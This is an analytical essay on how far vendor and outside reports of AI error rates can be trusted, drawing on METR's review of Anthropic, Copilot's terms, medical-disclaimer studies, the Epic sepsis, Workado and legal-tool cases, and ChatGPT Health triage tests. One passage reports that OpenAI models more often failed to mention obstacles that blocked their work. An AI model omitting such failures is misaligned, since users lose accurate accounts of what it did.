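Two studies from the same research coalition give some idea of who tests what. The larger one, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), compiles about 102,000 public results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Thirty organizations contributed the results, which came from leaderboards, testing software and direct submissions. The researchers also reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 specialists to work out what a test report should contain.

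Of nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2 percent had results from only one party, so readers nearly always lack a second result to compare with the first. The one party was usually someone other than the model's vendor. Results from the vendor alone made up 15.1 percent for agentic benchmarks (in which a model carries out a task over several steps), 12.5 percent for general ones and 0.8 percent for safety ones.

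When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's threshold of 5 percent in 94 of 181 cases. Differences in how they ran the tests could explain many of these gaps, and the threshold doesn't account for chance. But readers usually can't check whether they do, because 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

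For 180 pairings that both vendors and outsiders had reported, the vendors' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 percent of them on average. The true gap could be smaller, because a vendor may have published its settings in a document that the collection missed. But outsiders also left out most of the settings, so handing them the testing would not by itself make the results repeatable.

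In any case, few of the 102,000 results would help a user decide what to check. A benchmark score is an error rate on the benchmark's questions, and the benchmark's documentation should explain how those questions relate to real work. The researchers looked for documentation that included each benchmark's intended uses and known limitations, and the median benchmark had 10.7 percent of what they looked for.

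The other study, by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, compared what developers and outsiders report about AI's social impacts. They scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources from after release, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. The scores measured coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and differences in performance between groups of people. They also interviewed developers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders' reporting was broader and more rigorous on bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups.

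The study's design may explain part of that difference. The researchers accepted outsiders' papers only if they had passed peer review, but the developers' reports included blog posts and press releases. Some of the researchers disclose that they had also worked on models or tests in the sample. Of the seven subjects, only performance across groups has much to do with whether a user can rely on an answer. But according to the interviews, developers gave low priority to disclosures that only they can make with authority, such as where their data came from, unless those disclosures helped to sell the product or comply with a rule. There is little reason to expect developers to be more forthcoming about error rates.

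### Test access and disclosure duties

Outsiders can test any product on sale without asking the vendor. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Such tests can measure error rates and uncover failures, but they can't show what users ask most often or what the vendor plans to change next month.

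Anyone who wants guidance ready when a product is released needs access beforehand, and the vendor decides how much to give. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, for ten business days before its release. It ran a small number of tests and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including the company's own scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. A reader who saw only the words "independent evaluation" would probably assume more independence than this, but METR, to its credit, put these facts at the top of the page.

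When the law requires a vendor to disclose information, nobody has to stay on good terms with the vendor to get it. The EU's Article 13 will work this way for high-risk systems, and the American rule on source attributes does so until the end of December. But such a duty covers only the facts the law lists, and a published figure can still be wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to support its conclusion that the company's models posed very little risk of automating research in ways that led to catastrophe. METR (2026), which saw unpublished material, found that the report had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate.

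Accurate wording can mislead too. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The published statement was consistent with the company's central estimate, but only someone who had read both versions could see how close that estimate was to two. A vendor that describes a 4.9 percent error rate as "below 5 percent" does the same thing, although the reader loses less information.

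### What METR could see inside Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic had given it unusual access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it could help people with bad intentions and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them share their conclusions. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own understanding.

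The fullest trial of this idea so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It covers how fast Anthropic's models are improving rather than how often Claude's answers are right, but reviewing a vendor's error records from the inside would involve the same arrangements. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment.

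Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Neither 1.3 times nor three times as fast would have surprised them.

Readers can examine only some of the reasons. METR published an analysis of an index of benchmark scores, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other choices of method gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the index alone is weak support for "about twice". METR had also seen internal measures of progress, forecasts and details of what might slow the research down. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it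 could publish. It may have one, but readers can't check, and METR itself wrote that they must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The arrangement still had strengths. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know roughly where information is missing. METR also published an unwelcome finding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

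However, Anthropic could decline requests for data as well as make redactions. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

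Reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill have reason to soften their criticism. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that METR needs strong working relationships with companies and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. The report also acknowledges that METR left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solid enough nor very relevant. Any of the four companies could have left the pilot without the public learning of it, if it left before approving the use of its private information.

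Before the November assessment, the critic SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that such a reviewer can't be a meaningful check at all. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, shares a building with employees of AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The objection about authority is sound, as the abandoned check on computing power illustrates, but the conclusion goes too far, since METR contradicted the company in public two months later. Still, a reviewer that can embarrass a company only while the company allows it is a poor substitute for one with a legal right to the records. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic for permitting the investigation, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

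Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason to hide training methods, but it would be a much weaker reason to hide how often a chatbot misjudges chest pain, because a competitor can't build a better model from that number. Vendors would have a better case for withholding some failure patterns, such as a trick that gets around a safety filter. They might simply prefer that customers not see the figures, but a reviewer has no duty to respect that wish.

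The distinction matters because users need numbers. A clinic can't use "the reviewers consider this tool reliable" to calculate when to believe an alarm, and the shop can't compare it with a threshold of 0.5 percent. If a vendor shows a reviewer its error rates but lets the reviewer publish only a general verdict, users learn that someone competent has looked but not what they should check.

Staffing is also a limit. METR spent roughly half a person-year on one question at one company, and trust guidance for a general chatbot would have to cover hundreds of tasks and keep up with new versions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had given six METR employees desks, equipment and access to internal tools, while keeping the power to require some redactions. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the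 AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Six people could not grade 600 answers for every task that matters to users, but they could check the vendor's grading of a sample of those answers.

Anyone who relies on reviewed guidance should find out what the vendor agreed to before the review began. The agreement should let the reviewer publish error rates by task without the vendor's approval, identify anything the vendor removed, and say publicly if the vendor ends the review early. Even with such an agreement, the reviewer will know no more than the vendor about how many of a clinic's patients are ill or what a wrong refund costs a shop.

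## Check the vendor's draft for what its interests distort

Even a vendor with good data on its product's errors has a financial stake in which figures it publishes. Claiming that the product is reliable helps the vendor sell it, while warnings that cover everything help in court. These two pressures are unlikely to produce a balanced draft, because they usually shape different documents and neither gives the vendor much reason to distinguish one task from another.

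Suppose a chatbot gets 99 percent of spelling corrections right but only 70 percent of tax questions. The marketing department calls it dependable and the legal department tells users not to depend on it, but neither tells them that the tax answers are the ones to check. A customer who believes the marketing may file a wrong tax return, while one who follows the legal warning will waste time checking spelling corrections that are almost always right.

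### Copilot's advertising and its terms

Microsoft has sent both messages about Copilot, its AI assistant. The *Copilot Terms of Use* that took effect on October 24, 2025 state that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and tell users not to rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). Users also agree to cover Microsoft's losses and legal fees from claims over their use of Copilot. Yet the same terms cover shopping through Copilot and having it carry out tasks for users, who are solely responsible for those tasks.

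The clause became widely known in early April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) contrasted it with ads that show Copilot helping to devise business strategy, and guessed that a lawyer had gone too far. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* quoted a Microsoft spokesperson, who called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing and said that Microsoft would change it in the next update.

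That explanation is only partly convincing. Versions of the terms going back to 2023 did describe the service as "for entertainment purposes", but Microsoft added the word "only" when it rewrote the terms in October 2025.

Microsoft's better defense is that these terms generally don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version sold with its office software, so some of the business advertising may concern a product with a different contract. However, Microsoft once told users of another workplace version, Copilot with commercial data protection, not to use it "for advice of any kind". The versions are also getting harder for users to tell apart, because in August 2026 Microsoft began moving people to an updated Copilot app that accepts both personal and work accounts. Which documents apply can now depend on the account someone has signed in with.

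Microsoft has revised other texts about Copilot since April. In its *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot (for individuals)*, dated August 18, Microsoft (2026) lists research, file analysis and sending email among the intended uses. The note is much better guidance than the terms. It warns that Copilot can misrepresent a good source, that it performs best in English, and that users should closely monitor agents whose actions could be irreversible. But Microsoft says good performance means that the application "performs as users expect", because two users may disagree about how useful an answer is. That standard may be sensible for a poem, but it is a poor one for factual questions, because a user who doesn't notice an error will think the product performed as expected. For three months, ChatGPT would have met this standard for the man who replaced his table salt with bromide.

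Microsoft's *Updates* lists changes to the company's general Services Agreement from September 30, 2026, including a clarification of which versions of Copilot it covers. ConductAtlas' *microsoft copilot terms of service*, an automated archive, reproduces two clauses from the new agreement. One caps damages for free services at $10, and the other prohibits using the AI services without appropriate human oversight for decisions that may seriously affect someone's legal position, finances or job opportunities. The second is closer to guidance because it names kinds of decisions, but it doesn't specify what the human should look for.

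The entertainment clause is in the separate Copilot terms, where a prospective user can check whether Microsoft has kept its promise. If Microsoft only replaces the clause with a statement that Copilot can make mistakes, people will stop joking about it, but users will know no more about which answers to check. Other vendors' terms have the same weakness. ITPro found that xAI and OpenAI both tell users not to rely on output as the "sole source of truth". Because the two companies use the same phrase for different products, it is unlikely to describe what either product does badly.

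### The decline of medical disclaimers

The risk of liability doesn't always lead vendors to keep their warnings. Their contracts are still full of warnings, but their chatbots' answers contain far fewer than they used to. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 text models released between 2022 and 2025 by asking each one 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers stating explicitly that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 12.4 percent for the 2023 models, 7.5 percent for the 2024 models and 0.97 percent for the 2025 models.

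The researchers also showed 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images to models that can interpret pictures. They report a drop from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025.

Disclaimers did become rarer, but some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022. The 2025 figure for images is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included a disclaimer for 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type. A simple average across the four 2025 models would be about 10 percent. The researchers also used the models through programming interfaces, so they would not have seen any notice that a chatbot's app keeps beside the conversation.

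Sharma and colleagues regard the decline as a danger and want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. How much users have lost depends on how useful the old disclaimers were. "I am not a doctor" is true of every answer a chatbot gives, so it can't help anyone pick out the wrong ones. The distribution of the disclaimers is more worrying than their number. If anything, a question about a drug interaction calls for more caution than one about a sore throat, but across all years and models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1 percent of answers about symptoms and treatment, 4.8 percent of those about emergencies, and only 2.5 percent of those about drug safety and interactions.

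For images, models with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Vendors may have sensibly dropped warnings as their products improved, or accuracy may have risen and disclaimers fallen over the same years for unrelated reasons. We can't tell which from the study.

How often AI answers carry warnings also depends on what counts as a warning. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, did. In July 2025 they put 227 questions from real patients to four models, and 97 percent of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional. The difference in definition largely explains why one study found warnings in under 1 percent of recent answers and the other found them in nearly all. For the woman with chest pain, being told to go to the emergency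 department matters far more than being told that she is talking to an AI.

These referrals only partly matched the patients' needs. A doctor and a psychologist had sorted the questions by urgency. Of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions, 156 explicitly advised the patient to see a professional. But three of the four models also gave that advice in most of their answers to low-urgency questions, which the two raters thought suitable for self-care or a delayed visit. Advice given to nearly everyone is another kind of blanket warning, and it can crowd waiting rooms with patients who could have waited or cared for themselves.

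The models recommended more urgent care for more urgent cases, though not consistently. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended urgent care in 23 of its 227 answers, two of them to low-urgency questions. Since the raters classed 40 questions as high-urgency, at least 19 of those patients received less urgent advice. That advice may have been right for some of them, because the high-urgency class included people who needed a timely appointment rather than an ambulance. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and its agreement with human doctors was only moderate to substantial.

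It isn't clear that disclaimers change what people do. Reis and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that disclaimers alone may have little effect, but also an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. On this evidence, I would not call the disappearance of the disclaimers a great loss.

  

What matters more is whether warnings are commoner on wrong answers than on right ones, and neither study measured that.

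### Choosing among true results

A vendor can mislead its customers without printing a single false number. Suppose a product's true accuracy on some task is 80 percent, and the vendor tests it on five sets of 100 questions, all equally hard. Chance will make some scores higher than others. The typical deviation of one score from the true value is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

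The best of five such scores averages about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, which gives 80 + 1.16 × 4, or about 85 percent. The vendor can then publish "85 percent accurate in testing" and cite a real test result. With 20 sets to choose from, the best score would average about 87 percent. Scores vary less on larger sets, so the best of five sets of 1,000 questions would average only about 81.5 percent.

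Understating the error rate by five percentage points can change what a user should do. Suppose the shop from the earlier example still pays $2 to check a reply, catches 80 percent of errors, and loses $14 from each one it misses. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 2 / (0.8 × 14), or about 18 percent. If the shop relied on the published rate of 15 percent, it would stop checking, when it should continue because the true rate is 20 percent.

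Nobody can detect this from the published score, but the vendor can correct it with little extra work because it has already run the other four tests. If it reports the average of all five, the expected result is the true 80 percent, and the typical deviation falls below 2 points. A customer can also ask for a new set of questions, on which the product will again average 80 percent.

Real vendors have more to choose from than five equal sets. They can pick the easiest type of question, the most favorable instructions to the model, or the most lenient definition of a correct answer. Some of this happens without any intent to deceive, because a team is more likely to look for faults in the test after a disappointing score than after a good one.

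### Accuracy on the wrong kind of text

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss. Workado told customers it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing.

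If the detector did work well on academic writing, Workado could have said so and told customers not to use it on anything else. That guidance would have been useful to teachers, but it would also have given magazine editors and website owners a reason not to buy the product. A vendor's sales staff are therefore poorly placed to write it.

The FTC approved its final order 3–0. Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports one year after the order and annually for the next three years. A violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

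Like the substantiation rule, the order doesn't require any guidance. Workado can comply by making no accuracy claims, and its customers still wouldn't know which texts the detector can handle.

### Two older claims that outsiders tested

Hospitals and law firms have more expertise than most buyers, but they too have bought AI tools based on figures or promises that looked much worse after outside testing.

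Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 across more than 38,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert setting they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, and about 12 percent of those alerts were right.

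Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which Epic expects customers to do before they use it. Tuning can matter because hospitals differ in their patients and records. But if the better figures depended on tuning, Epic needed to say so next to them.

In a later University of Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model's performance dropped to about the level of chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they had ordered. A developer who included later predictions could truthfully report a much better figure, but a nurse needs the warning before the doctor suspects sepsis. The Michigan figures describe the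 old version of the model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

How often a legal research tool hallucinates depends on what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis advertised that its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival Westlaw, promoted its reliance on trusted legal content as a way to avoid invented answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, 2024) tested both companies' tools and GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, on about 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17 percent of its answers, Westlaw's assistant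 in 33 percent and GPT-4 in 43 percent.

LexisNexis replied that its promise was about the links, which lead to real documents. A citation can meet that promise and still be useless, because the real case may have nothing to do with the question. A lawyer who took "hallucination-free" to mean they could skip reading the cases would have misunderstood the advertisement, and that misunderstanding helped to sell the product.

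Thomson Reuters had a stronger reply. It said its own testing showed about 90 percent accuracy, and that the researchers had used types of questions its customers rarely ask. The study did include deliberately difficult questions, some with false premises, so its error rates may well overstate the errors in everyday research. But outsiders could not check the 90 percent figure or see what customers asked. Thomson Reuters had also denied the researchers access to its Westlaw tool until after they published results for another of its products.

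Both companies have since released newer research tools, so these percentages are out of date as well. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison in which three specialist legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 percent on legal research questions, and lawyers scored 69 percent. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, so their customers couldn't use the comparison to find out whether the tools had improved.

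These cases partly support an argument often made for vendor-written guidance, that vendors will want to protect their reputations. Epic changed its model, Thomson Reuters opened its product to the researchers, and Microsoft promised to rewrite its terms, but each acted after outsiders had published something embarrassing. Reputation also works only where customers can eventually recognize a mistake. A law firm will find out that a case was invented when the judge can't find it, but a Workado customer who wrongly accused a writer of using AI might never learn the truth.

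### When a vendor publishes bad news

The best reason to trust vendors with the draft is that they sometimes reveal faults that nobody else could have found. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as the previous one on most tests of whether they behave as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But it also reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

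This is valuable to users because someone who asks an AI agent to summarize ten contracts now has a reason to ask which ones it opened. An outsider would first have had to think of the right test, whereas OpenAI already had the results and included them in its announcement of the models.

When OpenAI disclosed the omissions, it had already added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduced them. A company can publish a fault more easily when it can also report progress in fixing it. Admitting some faults also makes a vendor's other statements more believable, so even a vendor that cared only about sales would have reason to admit a few minor ones. A candid paragraph therefore shouldn't persuade a reader that the rest of the document is complete, though it does show that a vendor's draft can contain useful facts.

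### A checklist for reading the draft

Suppose a supplier sends a clinic this guidance for a tool that decides which callers need emergency care: "Our assistant is 94 percent accurate. It can make mistakes and does not replace professional judgment." The accuracy figure helps sell the tool, and the disclaimer helps protect the supplier from legal claims. The clinic should take the steps below before accepting the text.

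1. Ask which callers, which version of the tool and which dates the 94 percent refers to. A figure for adults tells a pediatric clinic very little.
2. Ask for missed emergencies and false alarms separately, since overall accuracy can hide both.
3. Ask how many tests the supplier ran, and get the results of all of them, including any it abandoned. For a new test, agree on the questions and the scoring beforehand.
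4. Find out what counted as a correct answer and when the tool gave it. A tool that recognizes an emergency only after a nurse has typed "possible heart attack" is of little use.
5. Put a competitor's name into each warning. If the warning is just as true of the competitor's product, ask the supplier to replace it with a specific failure of its own.
6. Look for at least one task that the user may leave unchecked. If there is none, ask whether the supplier's tests really support checking everything, or whether its lawyers preferred it that way.
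7. Ask what users complain about most and what got worse in the latest version. A supplier that answers "nothing" to both has probably not looked.
8. Compare the draft with the supplier's advertisements and contract. Where they conflict, have the supplier correct one of them in writing.
9. For any outside test, find out who paid for it and whether the supplier could have stopped its publication.

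The answers might show that the supplier tested version 3 in May on 600 calls from adults, 60 of which were emergencies. The tool recognized 42 of the 60 emergencies and correctly classed 522 of the other 540 calls as non-urgent. It was right about 564 of the 600 calls, which is indeed 94 percent, but it missed three in ten emergencies. The clinic could then replace the supplier's two sentences with these: "In a test on 600 calls from adults, this tool missed 18 of 60 emergencies. A nurse must review every call that it classes as non-urgent. We have no results for children."

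## Weigh guidance from consumer agencies and outside testers

A clinic can refuse to buy a tool until the vendor answers its questions, but someone using a chatbot at home has no such leverage and depends on what outsiders find. Government consumer agencies mostly police vendors, non-profit consumer groups advise the public and rate products, and academic researchers run tests and publish the details.

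Government agencies offer users little to act on. The FTC challenges vendors over misleading claims, but doesn't tell people which answers to check. The British government pays for some testing. Its AI Security Institute funded *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026).

### Advice and ratings from consumer groups

Consumer Reports is best known for testing products, but its 2026 article on health chatbots offers general advice without testing or ranking any. It warns that fabrications are hard to spot, an answer may not apply to the reader, and personal information may not stay private, and it advises readers to double-check what they learn before acting on it. In July, News4JAX's *Should you trust AI to answer your health questions* (2026) relayed the organization's advice to use AI as a starting point and "always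 verify" with sources such as MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site.

This advice is reasonable but hard to use. The article warns that people often can't tell an AI's answer from a doctor's, and often rate the AI's higher even when it is less accurate. Readers who can't see which answers are doubtful have to check them all, so they might as well start with MedlinePlus. But MedlinePlus can't diagnose whether the woman with chest pain has strained a muscle.

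Advice can be more specific without any testing. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, Riddle (2026) reports that Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard, recommends using a chatbot just before or after seeing a doctor and discourages using one to triage an emergency. Patients can follow this advice, though it is one expert's judgment.

The British consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, and its experts rated the answers. TechRound lists the scores: Perplexity 71, Google's AI Overviews 70, Gemini 69, Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55. This comparison could help someone choose a tool, and no vendor is likely to publish one like it. However, gaps of one point on 40 questions mean very little.

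The scores are less helpful for deciding whether to believe an answer, because they combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. In a separate test of personal finance questions, Which? marked each of five qualities out of 20, so an answer could get nothing for accuracy and still score 80. Real markers would probably take points off elsewhere for a false answer, but a score of 71 still doesn't mean that 71 percent of answers are right. TechRound prints the scores as percentages, so readers could easily misread them that way. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* gives more practical help when it describes the tools as very useful for basic research, such as summarizing what is on the web.

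For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The German broadcaster's summary, DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, reports that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45 percent of cases, a count that includes answers with poor sourcing as well as false ones. EBU (2025) reports major accuracy problems in 20 percent of answers, which is the better figure for judging whether the facts are right. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

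An earlier BBC test, from December 2024, produced a figure of 51 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The EBU report finds some improvement since then but warns that the two results are not directly comparable, so the six-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much the assistants improved.

### What the ChatGPT Health study tested

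The best-known outside test of a consumer AI product in 2026 was of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI opened to a small group of early users on January 7. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but it also states that doctors' feedback shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Advising someone how urgently to see a doctor is triage. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing the product's triage on January 9.

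Ramaswamy, Tyagi, Hugo and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in Nature Medicine on February 23. They wrote 60 scenarios in 21 specialties by describing 30 medical situations twice, once with measurements such as lab results and once without. They ran each scenario under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had commented on how serious the symptoms were, for instance by playing them down. In each of the 960 resulting interactions, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room now.

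The finding that made the news was that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 percent of emergencies. The figure comes from 33 of 64 answers, and the 64 covered only two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 16 | 13 |
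| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 16 | 5 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

The researchers added the last row after a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, and they left it out of the 52 percent figure. Including it would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17 percent. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in ordinary use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The separate rows are more informative because they show that in January 2026 the product recognized textbook emergencies but usually underestimated a worsening asthma attack.

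The 960 interactions in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues amount to fewer than 960 separate tests. A referee objected in the peer review file that most of the variations barely affected the advice, so the researchers were largely repeating the same questions.

Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says "three independent physicians" determined the correct answers. They worked independently of one another, used guidelines from 56 medical societies and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). But all three co-wrote the study.

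In half of the scenarios, the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels of urgency. The 52 percent excludes appendicitis because they accepted both the emergency room and a doctor within 48 hours. If they had done the same for asthma, the rate would have been 5 of 32, or 16 percent. They did not because, in the version with measurements, the patient had a poor breathing test and raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which they took as signs of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

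Some findings that got less attention would make better guidance. In the borderline scenarios, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 answers when the prompt included someone's opinion of how serious the symptoms were, and in 8 of 240 when it didn't. This result comes from 15 medical situations rather than two, and it suggests leaving other people's opinions out of questions to the chatbot. Asking the chatbot how sure it is doesn't help identify wrong answers, since ChatGPT Health's average stated confidence was 79 percent when it was right and 76 percent when it was wrong. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the same problem in other chatbots, which reported high confidence in all 23 psychiatric emergencies they underestimated.

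The 52 percent figure is almost irrelevant to the woman with chest pain. In the clear-cut heart scenarios, ChatGPT Health never advised less urgent care than the physicians did, and it advised more urgent care in 22 of 64 answers. But none of those scenarios was a heart attack in progress, so she shouldn't take much comfort from them.

### OpenAI's objection and a re-test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, the company also told NBC News that people are meant to use the product through back-and-forth questions. The study's prompts did rule this out by instructing ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter even if it would normally ask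 questions first.

Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, responded to the disclaimer by saying that people will use the product this way whatever OpenAI intends, so someone has to find out where it fails. He did not answer the complaint about the prompts, but the paper argues that real patients give less complete information than its scenarios did, so the product would be unlikely to do better with them. The Oxford study that Riddle describes offers some support for this. People in that study talked to chatbots about invented medical cases and chose the right next step only 43 percent of the time. OpenAI answered that the researchers had used an older version and that it had since dealt with some of the problems.

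Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 scenarios to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. With the original prompts, the models under-triaged asthma and ketoacidosis in 17 percent of their answers. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios as ordinary patients' messages and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50 percent. When they sent the same messages but required a one-letter answer, it was 21 percent.

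The 50 percent figure makes the answers look worse than they were. All the free answers that counted as too low advised the patient to be seen the same day, and many added when to go straight to the emergency room, for example if a home test showed high ketones. The four-point scale has no category for such advice, so the graders put it under "24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers rated most of them safe, and disagreed with Mount Sinai's view that the asthma attack could only be an emergency.

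The format matters a great deal, but this only partly vindicates OpenAI. Letting the models answer in their own words made the measured results worse. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency room in all 12 attempts. ChatGPT Health had advised waiting when given identical wording, so the prompt can't fully explain that failure.

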